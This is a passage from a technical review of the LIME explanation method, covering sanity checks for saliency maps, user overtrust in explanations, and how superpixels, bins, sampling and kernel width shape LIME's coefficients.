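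Their remedy is to make falsifiable claims, which some possible result would prove wrong. They give the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears. "The network looks at the ears" is hard to refute. A falsifiable version might be that hiding the ears lowers the network's score for "cat" more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. LIME is well suited to making such claims because each coefficient is a prediction of how much the output will change, though a highlighted photograph shown without its coefficients leaves that prediction out.

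Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential for building understanding and would choose an intuitive method over an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal, but they object that researchers often fail to test it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, adopt the same standard and add that claims about a model should be reproducible and predictive. They find that methods more ambitious than heatmaps often fall short too. For example, the same intervention on a feature inside a network may affect similar inputs differently.

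### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

One way to test an explanation method without relying on human judgment is to apply it to a network that has nothing to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with several methods that make heatmaps of important pixels. Most of these methods start from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

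In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's learned settings with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The new network had to memorise the labels to reach over 95% accuracy on its training images, and it did no better than chance on new images. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

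The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model. People notice edges in a picture, so these heatmaps looked convincing.

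Heatmaps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, changed in a way that a viewer could easily miss. The shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But each pixel in a heatmap also has a sign, which shows whether it counts for or against the class. When the researchers included the signs in a numerical comparison, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

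These findings do not directly apply to LIME, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. LIME computes its coefficients from the model's outputs, so a network with different outputs gets different coefficients. Only the superpixel outlines come from the photograph alone.

The verdicts on particular methods are also disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. Their heatmaps highlighted the object that mattered when the network was trained, but not when it was random. The outcome of the test therefore depends on the task. This result supports guided backpropagation more than it supports judging heatmaps by eye, since many ordinary photographs contain one main object, and a heatmap that highlights it will look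 right whether or not it reflects what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still tell its users nothing useful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to other ways of studying networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain activity related to emotion. For a similar demonstration in the paper, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model whose weights they had all set at random. Their analysis still found internal signals that correlated with whether a review was positive. They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because a standard statistical correction removes those correlations. They recommend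 also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting how the results differ. Many LIME users can't do this because they can only query the network.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Expertise doesn't protect people from trusting explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools other than LIME. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, a kind of glass-box model, which is simple enough for a person to see directly how it uses each feature.

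The researchers first watched 11 people at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. They had built six common data problems into the task. In one, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Participants noticed only 2.5 of the problems on average, and four of the 11 noticed the altered ages. Yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7. One looked at the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

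The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the tool's real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. The two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations. One participant who saw a rearranged chart wrote that it "makes actual sense".

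The rearranged charts did lower people's confidence in the model. Kaur and colleagues found this reassuring, and it suggests that participants read the charts and noticed something odd. But the model was the same in both groups and only the explanation was false, so participants should have doubted the explanation. Instead, as with the guitar photograph in 2016, people accepted the explanation and adjusted their opinion of the model.

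*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies that found similar trust in explanations that language models write for their own answers. People often found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may still be faithful, as the paper notes, because it may accurately describe the faulty reasoning. But it makes the error harder to spot.

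### Truth about the model and truth about the data

Viewers can also go wrong by treating an explanation as a claim about the world. Snow raised the husky classifier's score for "wolf", but it is no guide to telling wolves from huskies. Someone who rejects the explanation because snow doesn't make an animal a wolf is checking it against facts about the animals instead of the classifier's behavior. Others make the opposite mistake and accept a correct explanation of a model as a discovery about its subject.

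*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 94% of them using SHAP and 13% LIME. In 42.5% of the papers, researchers mistakenly treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, for example about what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

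To find out how risky this is, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets from formulas they had written themselves, so they knew how each feature affected the outcome. They trained an accurate model on each dataset and explained it with both methods. For LIME, they checked the direction of each effect by asking whether

sign(wⱼ · δ) = sign(G(x with δ added to feature j) − G(x))

Here wⱼ is LIME's coefficient for feature j, δ is a small change in that feature, and G is the true formula. The direction score is roughly the share of checks in which the two signs agree, with a separate rule for changes too small to matter. A second score, for strength, is the correlation between the feature importance rankings for the trained model and the true formula.

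Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but on the worst datasets LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, close to chance. A researcher with real data has no true formula to compare the explanation with, and usually can't tell whether their dataset is one that LIME handles badly.

A low score need not mean that LIME misdescribed the model, because LIME may have correctly described a model that learned something different from the true formula. This is especially likely when the strength score is low. Wang and colleagues obtained LIME's "true" ranking by running LIME on the true formula, so errors that LIME makes in both rankings tend to cancel out.

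Equally accurate models can differ a great deal, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues used SHAP to rank the features for each of the ten best models, whose accuracies lay within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, a feature came first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another. Both rankings could correctly describe their models. An expert who knew the true formula would have approved of one and rejected the other, but would not have learned whether either ranking was faithful to its model. The effect was strongest when features were correlated, since a model can then use one in place of another.

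Wang and colleagues found that when LIME ranked the features similarly across equally accurate models, its rankings tended to be closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.70. Disagreement across such models is therefore a useful warning sign that the rankings may be wrong. The correlation was only 0.22 for the direction of effects. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and other methods to test them, much as Leavitt and Morcos recommend for hypotheses about the model.

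### What human judgement is good for

Human judgement still matters, because only people can show whether they understand an explanation. Leavitt and Morcos criticise researchers who design explanations for people but never run controlled experiments with human participants. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that user performance matters for judging whether an explanation is useful.

Subject knowledge is also the best way to recognise a bad model, provided that the explanation is known to be faithful. It takes someone who knows about wolves to see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, because the outputs alone do not show this. If earlier tests have shown that an explanation describes the model, an odd-looking result counts against the model. Without those tests, either the model or the explanation may be at fault. Testing matters most when someone has a motive to deceive, since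 the owner of a biased model can make it yield innocuous explanations.

When an explanation looks odd, someone may delete the odd features to see whether the prediction changes. People are less likely to run this check when an explanation looks sensible, even though it is just as necessary.

### Asking people to predict the model's output

Researchers can also show people explanations, ask them to predict what the model will do, and check those predictions against its actual output. This involves people without asking for their approval. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this test because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The paper compares this approach with how LIME fits its surrogate.

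*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two common forms of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

Some tests that ask people to predict the model's output from an explanation give the answer away. LIME's standard display includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can read off the likely output. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system could also pass a careless test. If there are only two classes, a person who knows the right answer and sees commas highlighted can infer that the model chose the other class.

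Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new inputs again. Nobody saw an explanation of an input whose output they had to predict, because the explanation could have revealed the output. The researchers also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them and guessing the true answer would not help.

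The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with either excerpts from film reviews or a table of census records, and each group used one of five explanation methods. The results below for LIME combine both kinds of test.

| | Average accuracy before explanations, all methods | Change with LIME, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
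|---|---|---|---|
| Census table | 70.7% | +11.25 | ±8.83 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +0.99 | ±9.58 |

LIME clearly helped with the tabular data. Its effect with the reviews was close to zero, but the interval is wide enough to include a gain of ten points. No other method produced a significant gain on either dataset. Hase and Bansal ran only 39 tests across ten combinations of method and dataset, so each result comes from a few people.

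They also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model behaved as it did. The ratings did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. One method, which combined several kinds of explanation, was among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement. This is direct evidence against validating explanations by eye, because the same people judged the explanations and then tried to use them.

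A failure to predict the model's output may be due to the person rather than the explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the participants with a small machine-learning model, called an agent. After training on 16 examples, the agent predicted outputs with 94.2% accuracy with LIME's explanations and 82.3% without explanations. The people in Hase and Bansal's study scored 81.9% with them and 70.7% without. However, the agent may have had an easier task, because it received an explanation of each input whose output it had to predict.

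A prediction test is also only a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, studied this with 200 people and an imaginary AI that sorted line charts into two classes. Highlights on each chart marked the part the AI supposedly used. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting overlapped with the true region. The charts had no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. Each person practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

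Participants predicted less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%, but their accuracy did not fall further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. A test like this can therefore detect a badly wrong explanation but may miss a slightly wrong one, and a poor result may only mean that people could not use a good explanation.

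Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate their experience. The ratings tracked how well participants predicted the AI's answers only in the group whose explanations were fully correct, so participants in the other groups could not rely on their impressions to judge how well they understood the AI. Some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

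## What superpixels, bins and artificial samples do to the explanation

Even someone who reads LIME's coefficients correctly can learn only what the interpretable features can express. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of document image segmentation, points out that the regression runs on the on/off strings, not the images themselves. The strings don't record the tint of a photograph or the order of the words in a sentence, so neither can appear in the explanation.

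Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose this model measures only how much redder than blue a photograph is on average. By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour, which leaves the photograph's average colour unchanged. The model therefore gives every perturbed sample the same output as the original, and every coefficient is zero.

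If the user picks black as the replacement colour, each superpixel's coefficient grows with its size and the strength of its tint. In a photograph of a large brown horse, the explanation will highlight the horse. A viewer would probably conclude that the model associates horses with old photographs, although a sofa of the same colour and size would have the same effect.

### Why a shape loses weight when superpixels divide it

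Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the values that LIME's coefficients for an image approach as the number of samples grows. The general formula is long, but it becomes short when the kernel is so wide that all samples have about the same weight:

βⱼ = 2 · (E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x)])

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of superpixel j, E[f(x)] is the model's mean output over all perturbed samples, and E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] is its mean output over the samples in which superpixel j is present. The coefficient is twice the gap between these means. Each superpixel is present in half of the samples, so the overall mean lies halfway between the mean with the superpixel and the mean without it, and doubling the gap gives the full difference between those two. In the earlier example with two superpixels, the coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5.

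The formula also explains the earlier result for a detector whose shape spreads over p superpixels. The detector outputs 1 only if all p are present, which happens in one sample out of 2^p, so the mean output is 1/2^p. If one of them is certain to be present, only the other p − 1 are left to chance, and the mean output is 1/2^(p − 1). The coefficient of each superpixel is therefore:

β = 2 · (1/2^(p − 1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p − 1)

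A superpixel that contains none of the shape gets zero, because its presence makes no difference to the mean.

The formula does not depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If the edge of a superpixel cuts a single pixel off the shape, p rises from one to two, and the coefficient of the superpixel containing the rest of the shape falls from 1 to 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui consider the even division sensible, since only the superpixels that share the shape are relevant. That is fair when the model looks for one shape, because the relevant superpixels still rank highest.

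LIME's coefficients are less fair when the model uses two shapes. Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that if a model's output is a sum of parts, LIME's coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for those parts. Suppose half of a model's output comes from a shape inside one superpixel and half from a shape that spreads over four. Hiding either shape lowers the output by 0.5, so the model depends equally on both. But LIME gives the compact shape a coefficient of 0.5 and each piece of the other shape 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625. The compact shape therefore looks eight times as important as each piece of the other, and twice as important as all four together. This difference comes entirely from how the segmentation algorithm divided the picture.

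One remedy is to segment the picture differently, as several of the almost 50 LIME variants in Knab and colleagues' survey do. Their own variant, DSEG-LIME, outlines objects with Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and lets the user choose between coarse and fine pieces. Similarly, audioLIME separates recordings into sources such as piano, vocals and drums. Using whole objects as pieces makes a boundary less likely to split something the model uses, but it also limits how specific the explanation can be. If a dog is a single superpixel, no coefficient can show whether the model used its ears or its muzzle.

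### Replacing the linear formula with a tree

The other remedy keeps the superpixels but changes the surrogate. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposed a regression tree, which checks in sequence whether particular superpixels are present and gives an output at the end of each path, called a leaf. In the example with two superpixels, a tree can check whether A is on, then B, and so reproduce all four outputs exactly, which no linear formula can do. A single tree can also give the probabilities of several classes.

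*LIMETREE* (2025), the published version of the method, proves that a tree with one leaf for each on/off combination can match the model on every perturbed image. The number of leaves doubles with each superpixel, so 11 superpixels need 2,048 leaves. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 superpixels per photograph with quickshift, which would need more than a billion billion leaves. A perfect match is therefore practical only for a coarse segmentation. For tables, even a complete tree isn't guaranteed to match the model, because many different rows share the same on/off string and the model may give them different outputs.

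In tests on images and tabular data that covered the model's top three classes, the basic version of LIMEtree was more faithful than LIME at two-thirds of LIME's complexity. This comparison favours the tree, because the LIMEtree paper measures a tree's complexity as its depth divided by the number of features, and LIME's as the share of coefficients that are not zero. With nine features, a tree at two-thirds complexity is six levels deep and can have 64 leaves, while LIME has nine coefficients.

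A pilot study compared LIME with LIMEtree on eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw a picture divided into three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and had to work out how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another. They answered 25% more of the questions correctly with LIMEtree, but they all found it difficult or very difficult to extract explanations from the tree, while they all rated LIME easy or very easy to use. Eight people are too few to settle much, but the ratings fit the earlier evidence that ease and approval are poor guides to understanding.

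### When hiding a superpixel hides nothing

Even if an explanation perfectly matches the model's outputs on the perturbed images, it can only show how the model responds to those images. If a superpixel resembles its replacement, replacing it barely changes the image. The model's mean output is then about the same for samples with and without the superpixel, so the wide-kernel formula gives a coefficient close to zero, however much the model depends on that part of the picture.

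For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui found an exact expression that holds for any kernel width:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

The sum runs over the pixels u in superpixel j. Each pixel has a weight λᵤ in the model, a value ξᵤ in the original image and a value ξ̄ᵤ in the replacement. If the superpixel has a uniform colour and LIME replaces it with its average, every bracket is zero, so the weights have no effect.

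Garreau and Mardaoui showed a similar case with a handwritten digit and black as the replacement colour. The model had large weights in the lower right corner, where the image was already black, and LIME gave the superpixel there a coefficient of zero. This is correct in one sense, because black pixels have the value zero and add nothing to a linear model's output. But the explanation doesn't show that a pen stroke in that corner would have changed the output a lot.

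In photographs, Sokol and Flach expect the problem mainly in backgrounds, out-of-focus areas and very small superpixels, all of which tend to have a fairly uniform colour. They also point out that superpixels often follow the outlines of objects. Filling each one with its average colour then leaves a mosaic with the outlines still visible, and a network may recognise the object from them.

Sokol and Flach illustrated the effect of the colour used to hide superpixels with a photograph of a husky, which the Inception v3 network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They hid 10 of its 11 superpixels, leaving only the one with the highest coefficient. When they filled the hidden superpixels with average colours, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%. When they used black, it gave "Eskimo dog" 9% and "Siberian husky" 59%. The explanation changed too, although they reused the same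 on/off strings. The coefficients of the two most important superpixels were 0.41 and 0.33 with average colours, and 0.30 and 0.33 with black, so the two swapped places.

Sokol and Flach argue that filling superpixels with their average colour casts doubt on the importance of snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky example, because a patch of snow filled this way still looks like snow. The objection is sound in general but weak against that study. A replacement that still looks like snow should make snow seem less important than it is, and LIME highlighted the snow anyway. LIME is more likely to miss a model's reliance on snow, sky or a plain wall than to exaggerate it.

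Hiding superpixels with any fixed colour assumes that the model treats that colour as neutral, and it creates sharp edges between the hidden superpixels and the visible ones. SLICE, a variant covered in Knab and colleagues' survey, blurs the superpixels by an adaptive amount instead. Users of the standard software can at least run LIME with two or three replacement colours and distrust any coefficient that changes much.

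No replacement is neutral, because a coefficient always compares the image with some alternative. Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME and integrated gradients, a method that averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path between the original image and a replacement image. For 1,000 photographs and three large networks, they summed the integrated gradients over each superpixel and compared the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's. The mean overlap (intersection over union) was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The exact scores differed, and the link disappears for models such as random forests, whose outputs change in jumps. But for smooth models, both methods depend on what the replacement image looks like.

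Text can have this problem too, even though LIME can simply delete a word. What remains may be "I movie", which few models' training data will contain, so Sokol and Flach overstate the case when they write that deletion doesn't bias the explanation in any way.

### How bins change the explanation of a table

For tables, the pieces are bins of each numerical column. By default, LIME divides a column into four bins, each holding an equal share of the training data. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the input's values fall into, because the sampling, weights and fit don't use the exact values. Two inputs that share a bin in every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from random noise. The researchers tested this on wine data and could not distinguish the explanations of different points in the same set of bins.

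Suppose two age bins run from 28 to 37 and from 37 to 48. A 38-year-old gets the same explanation as a 47-year-old whose other values fall in the same bins. The model may give these two people quite different outputs, and their shared surrogate can't match both. A 36-year-old, who is much closer in age to the 38-year-old, may get a completely different explanation.

Under a wide kernel, the coefficient of a column is the model's mean output when the value is in the input's bin, minus its mean output when the value is in any other bin. This is the image formula again, except that with m bins the 2 becomes m/(m − 1). Some odd results follow even for the simplest model. Suppose the training values in a column are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the model adds the value to its output, so that raising the value by 1 always raises the output by 1. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for linear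 models then gives these coefficients, whatever the kernel width:

| Value in the input | Coefficient with four bins | Coefficient with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 5.1 | 10 | 5 |

With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For an input of 0.1, the coefficient is 2.5 minus the average of the other three (−0.83), which gives 3.33. Moving the input from −0.1 to 0.1 crosses a bin boundary and reverses the coefficient's sign, although the model's output changes by only 0.2. With five bins, both inputs lie in the middle bin. The average of that bin and the average of the others are both 0, so the coefficient is 0.

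Each number in the table is a correct measure of how the output in this bin compares with the output elsewhere. People who read a coefficient of zero as "this column doesn't matter", or a negative one as "raising the value lowers the output", are wrong for this model. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in an experiment with a linear model of ten columns, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. They object that merely changing the bins should not erase a meaningful feature.

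They also proved that, for a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight for that column. For any model, a column that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. A clearly non-zero coefficient is therefore good evidence that the model uses the column, but a coefficient near zero is poor evidence that the model ignores it.

A column can have a large coefficient even if it doesn't matter near the input. The clearest cases are decision trees, which divide the data into rectangles and give one output for each. For example, suppose a tree uses two columns, which LIME's bins divide into a grid of 16 cells, and outputs 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 15. For an input in that cell, the mean output is 1/4 when the first column's value stays in its bin and 0 when it leaves, so the first column gets a coefficient of 0.25 under a wide kernel.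 If the input is instead three bins away in the second column only, the model outputs 0 there and in every neighbouring cell, but the first column's coefficient is still 0.25 because it is calculated in the same way.

Garreau and von Luxburg produced this artefact with a tree trained on data with a single bump. It arises because LIME measures distance by counting the columns in which a sample's bin differs from the input's, so a cell three bins away in one column counts as no farther than an adjacent cell. The artefact can also affect random forests and models built from bell-shaped bumps. Garreau and von Luxburg expect it to be less visible with many columns, because inputs then line up with a distant bump less often. They suggest that weights based on the actual values might reduce it, but did not test this.

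To address the jumps at bin boundaries, the user can choose more and narrower bins or switch the bins off. Switching them off also changes how LIME draws its samples, which can introduce a different problem. Another option is a tree surrogate, which can learn from the original values and place its own cuts where the model's output changes.

### Samples that could not exist

LIME draws the value in each column separately, so its samples lose any relationship between columns in the training data. In census data, it can combine "husband" in one column with "never married" in another. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) distinguishes samples that are merely unusual from samples that break a known rule, for example by having a negative age. The second of its three experiments measured both.

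Burger measured how often adding random noise to real records produced unusual samples, using pairs of columns from a breast cancer dataset. A sample counted as unusual if it was farther from the training records than 90% of a separate set of real records were. The radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated, and adding independent noise to each made 66.4% of the samples unusual. Noise that preserved the correlation reduced this to 11.7%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the type of noise made almost no difference (7.5% against 7.3%).

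To measure broken rules, Burger used Adult, a dataset of US census records. The rules were that age, capital gain and capital loss can't be negative, and that weekly working hours must be between 0 and 168. Burger used each of three methods to draw 5,000 samples around each of 250 people, and separately checked the samples from LIME's own sampler.

| Sampling method | Columns | Samples that broke a rule |
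|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | age, education, capital gain, capital loss, hours | 72.865% |
| Noise that preserves correlations | the same five | 73.204% |
| Redrawing from the 150 nearest real records | the same five | 0% |
| LIME's own sampler, with bins switched off | age, hours and four columns of categories | 0.211% |

The rates near 73% come almost entirely from capital gain and capital loss. Most people in the dataset have neither, so both values are zero. Bell-shaped noise around zero is negative half the time. The chance that neither value is negative is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so about 75% of the samples break a rule. Preserving correlations doesn't help, because the noise still falls below zero as often as above it.

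LIME's rate is much lower mainly because Burger tested it on different columns. The six columns used for LIME left out capital gain and capital loss. The only numerical ones were age and hours, whose averages are so far above zero that a bell curve rarely reaches a negative value. The expected rate Burger calculated from the averages and spreads, 0.207%, is close to the measured one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that LIME's sampler is safer than the others. The sampler would probably have produced many negative values too if capital gain and capital loss had been included.

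The low rate also doesn't count other unrealistic features of the samples. In 99.9% of LIME's samples, age or hours was not a whole number, and in 5.3% a value lay outside the range of the training data. The rules covered only numerical values, so they would not have caught a sample describing a husband who had never married. In the paper's third experiment, a test for unusual records flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, compared with 10.1% of real ones.

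By default, LIME uses bins, which keep every value within the range of the training data. It therefore can't produce negative ages or negative capital gains, but it can still produce impossible combinations of values. Burger didn't test LIME with bins on.

### Whether samples should be realistic

Burger warns that unusual or impossible samples don't prove that the surrogate is inaccurate. Learning how a model treats ordinary applicants requires samples that resemble them, while testing whether it is robust to strange inputs requires strange samples. Burger objects to promising an explanation for plausible records and then fitting it to something else without saying so.

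Artificial samples also make it easier than realistic ones do to tell which of two related features a model uses. Suppose a tumour model uses the perimeter of cell nuclei and ignores their radius. In realistic samples the two rise and fall together, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects and may divide the credit between them. Sampling the features independently separates them, because some samples then have a small radius and a large perimeter. But the training data contained no such nuclei, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

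Many of the variants in Knab and colleagues' survey try to make the samples more realistic. Some learn the distribution of the training data and sample from it, and others use real records near the input. Comparisons between variants are scarce, since half have no public code and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME.

*ABLE* makes one of the broader recent comparisons, using 18 neural networks trained on six tabular datasets. One of the methods it compares, CALIME, infers causal relationships between the columns from a reference dataset and draws samples that respect them. GLIME builds the proximity weights into the sampling itself, and USLIME favours samples about which the model is uncertain. The paper's own method, also called ABLE, makes small changes to points near the input until the model's prediction flips, then flips it back, and fits the surrogate to the resulting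 pairs. Of the two versions of ABLE below, only one needs access to the network's gradients.

| Method | Mean R² | Mean stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |
| USLIME | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.16 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52.3 |
| ABLE, outputs only | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1 |
| ABLE, with gradients | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4 |

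Stability here is the overlap between the five most important features before and after adding a little noise to the input. The times are for the simplest of the three kinds of network.

The realistic sampler, CALIME, had a higher average R² than LIME, but it was far less stable and took several hundred times as long. It beat LIME's R² on all nine networks for breast cancer, mushrooms and forest cover, often by a wide margin, but on none of the nine for credit, census and car data. On one breast cancer network, R² rose from 0.236 with LIME to 0.911 with CALIME. Burger found nearly duplicate columns in the breast cancer table, so realistic sampling may help most where columns are strongly related, though three favourable tables are thin evidence.

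The R² values also need care, because the researchers scored each of the older methods on samples from its own sampling procedure. CALIME was scored on realistic records and LIME on more scattered ones, so part of the difference may reflect how hard each set of samples was to fit. ABLE had the best scores, though it doesn't aim for realism. It looks for a small change that flips the model's answer, whether or not the resulting record could exist.

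## What the neighbourhood's width and the linear fit do to the explanation

A kernel with a small width σ puts nearly all the weight on near copies of the input, whereas a wide kernel gives samples that keep little of the input almost as much weight as near copies. Changing the width alone can change the size of a coefficient, and even its sign.

### What each width measures

The detector that needs both superpixels had a coefficient of 0.5 for each when all four samples counted equally. Suppose that a narrow kernel leaves weight only on the intact image and the two images with one superpixel hidden. The model's outputs for these are 1, 0 and 0, so the surrogate has three numbers with which to match three outputs:

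w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₀ + w₁ = 0

w₀ + w₂ = 0

The solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₀ = −1. The fit is perfect, and each coefficient equals the drop in the model's output when only that superpixel is hidden. However, the formula gives −1 for an image with both superpixels hidden, where the model gives 0.

Most widths fall between these two cases. With Euclidean distance, each hidden superpixel multiplies a sample's weight by a = exp(−1/σ²), and each coefficient equals 1/(1 + a).

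| Kernel width σ | Weight with one superpixel off | Weight with both off | Each coefficient | Surrogate's output for the intact image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All of these coefficients are correct, but they measure different effects. The coefficient of 1 is the effect of hiding one superpixel and leaving the rest of the image alone. The coefficient of 0.5 is the average effect of hiding it when the other superpixel is hidden half the time. A user who sees only the highlighted image can't tell which effect the highlighting represents.

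The sign of a coefficient can change in the same way. For any model of two superpixels, A and B, the coefficient of A is a weighted average of A's effect when B is present and its effect when B is hidden. Suppose that A raises the output by 0.2 when B is present and lowers it by 0.4 when B is hidden. A narrow kernel then gives A a coefficient of about 0.2, and a very wide one gives it −0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a coefficient change sign when they varied the width for a smooth non-linear model trained on wine data. They call this worrying, because a trusting user would conclude at one width that the feature counts for the prediction and at another that it counts against it.

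The width matters most where the model's output changes quickly. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a model in which a band of one class lies between two regions of the other. The coefficients hardly differ between widths of 1 and 2 for an input deep inside one of the outer regions, but they differ a lot for inputs near the edge of the band. Users often most want explanations for inputs near the edge, since a small change could alter the decision.

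### Why nobody has a rule for choosing it

A good width would match the size of the region where the model is roughly linear, but someone who knew that region would already know much of what LIME is meant to reveal. *Green LIME* (2025) describes setting a reasonable width as difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the model is unclear. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller widths recovered the structure more clearly, but it identifies no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width on real data, where the structure is unknown.

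LIME's default neighbourhood for tables is wide. The software's formula gives a weight of 0.41 even to a sample that shares no bin with the input, however many columns the table has. The explanation is therefore closer to an average over the whole table than the word "local" suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless find the default satisfactory and recommend large widths, because small ones cause other problems.

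Narrowing the kernel also can't make up for sampling from too wide a region. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of slides from the university course Interpretable Machine Learning, gives the example of a decision tree, where features near the root affect inputs everywhere and features near the leaves matter only in small regions. If the samples come from the whole input space, the features near the root can hide those near the leaves, even with a small kernel width. The slides also show a random forest that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. LIME's straight boundaries do not follow the direction of the forest's boundary near the input at any of the widths shown. A proposed remedy is to sample instead around the closest point that the model puts in the other class.

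### How a feature can vanish from a linear model

A linear model should be the easiest case for LIME, because its slopes are the same everywhere and a linear surrogate could in principle copy them. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the coefficients LIME gives such a model on tabular data. They kept the bins but simplified other steps. In their version, the samples in each column follow one bell curve, the coefficients are not penalised, and the weights depend on the distance between the actual values instead of the on/off strings.

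The results are partly reassuring. As under the default settings, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero. For a smooth non-linear model of Boston house prices, the coefficients also roughly followed the local slopes.

However, the constant of proportionality differs from one feature to the next. The researchers tested the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten features, using a width of 1 and 10,000 samples. The two slopes are equal in size, but LIME's coefficients for them were about 11.4 and −4.1, and those for the other eight features were close to zero. A user would conclude that the first feature matters almost three times as much as the second. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient also dropped to zero. The first feature's coefficient was still clearly nonzero, so the width was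 not too small to give any explanation.

Their formula for the coefficients can be rewritten in a way that shows the cause:

coefficient = slope × (mean value inside the input's bin − mean value outside it)

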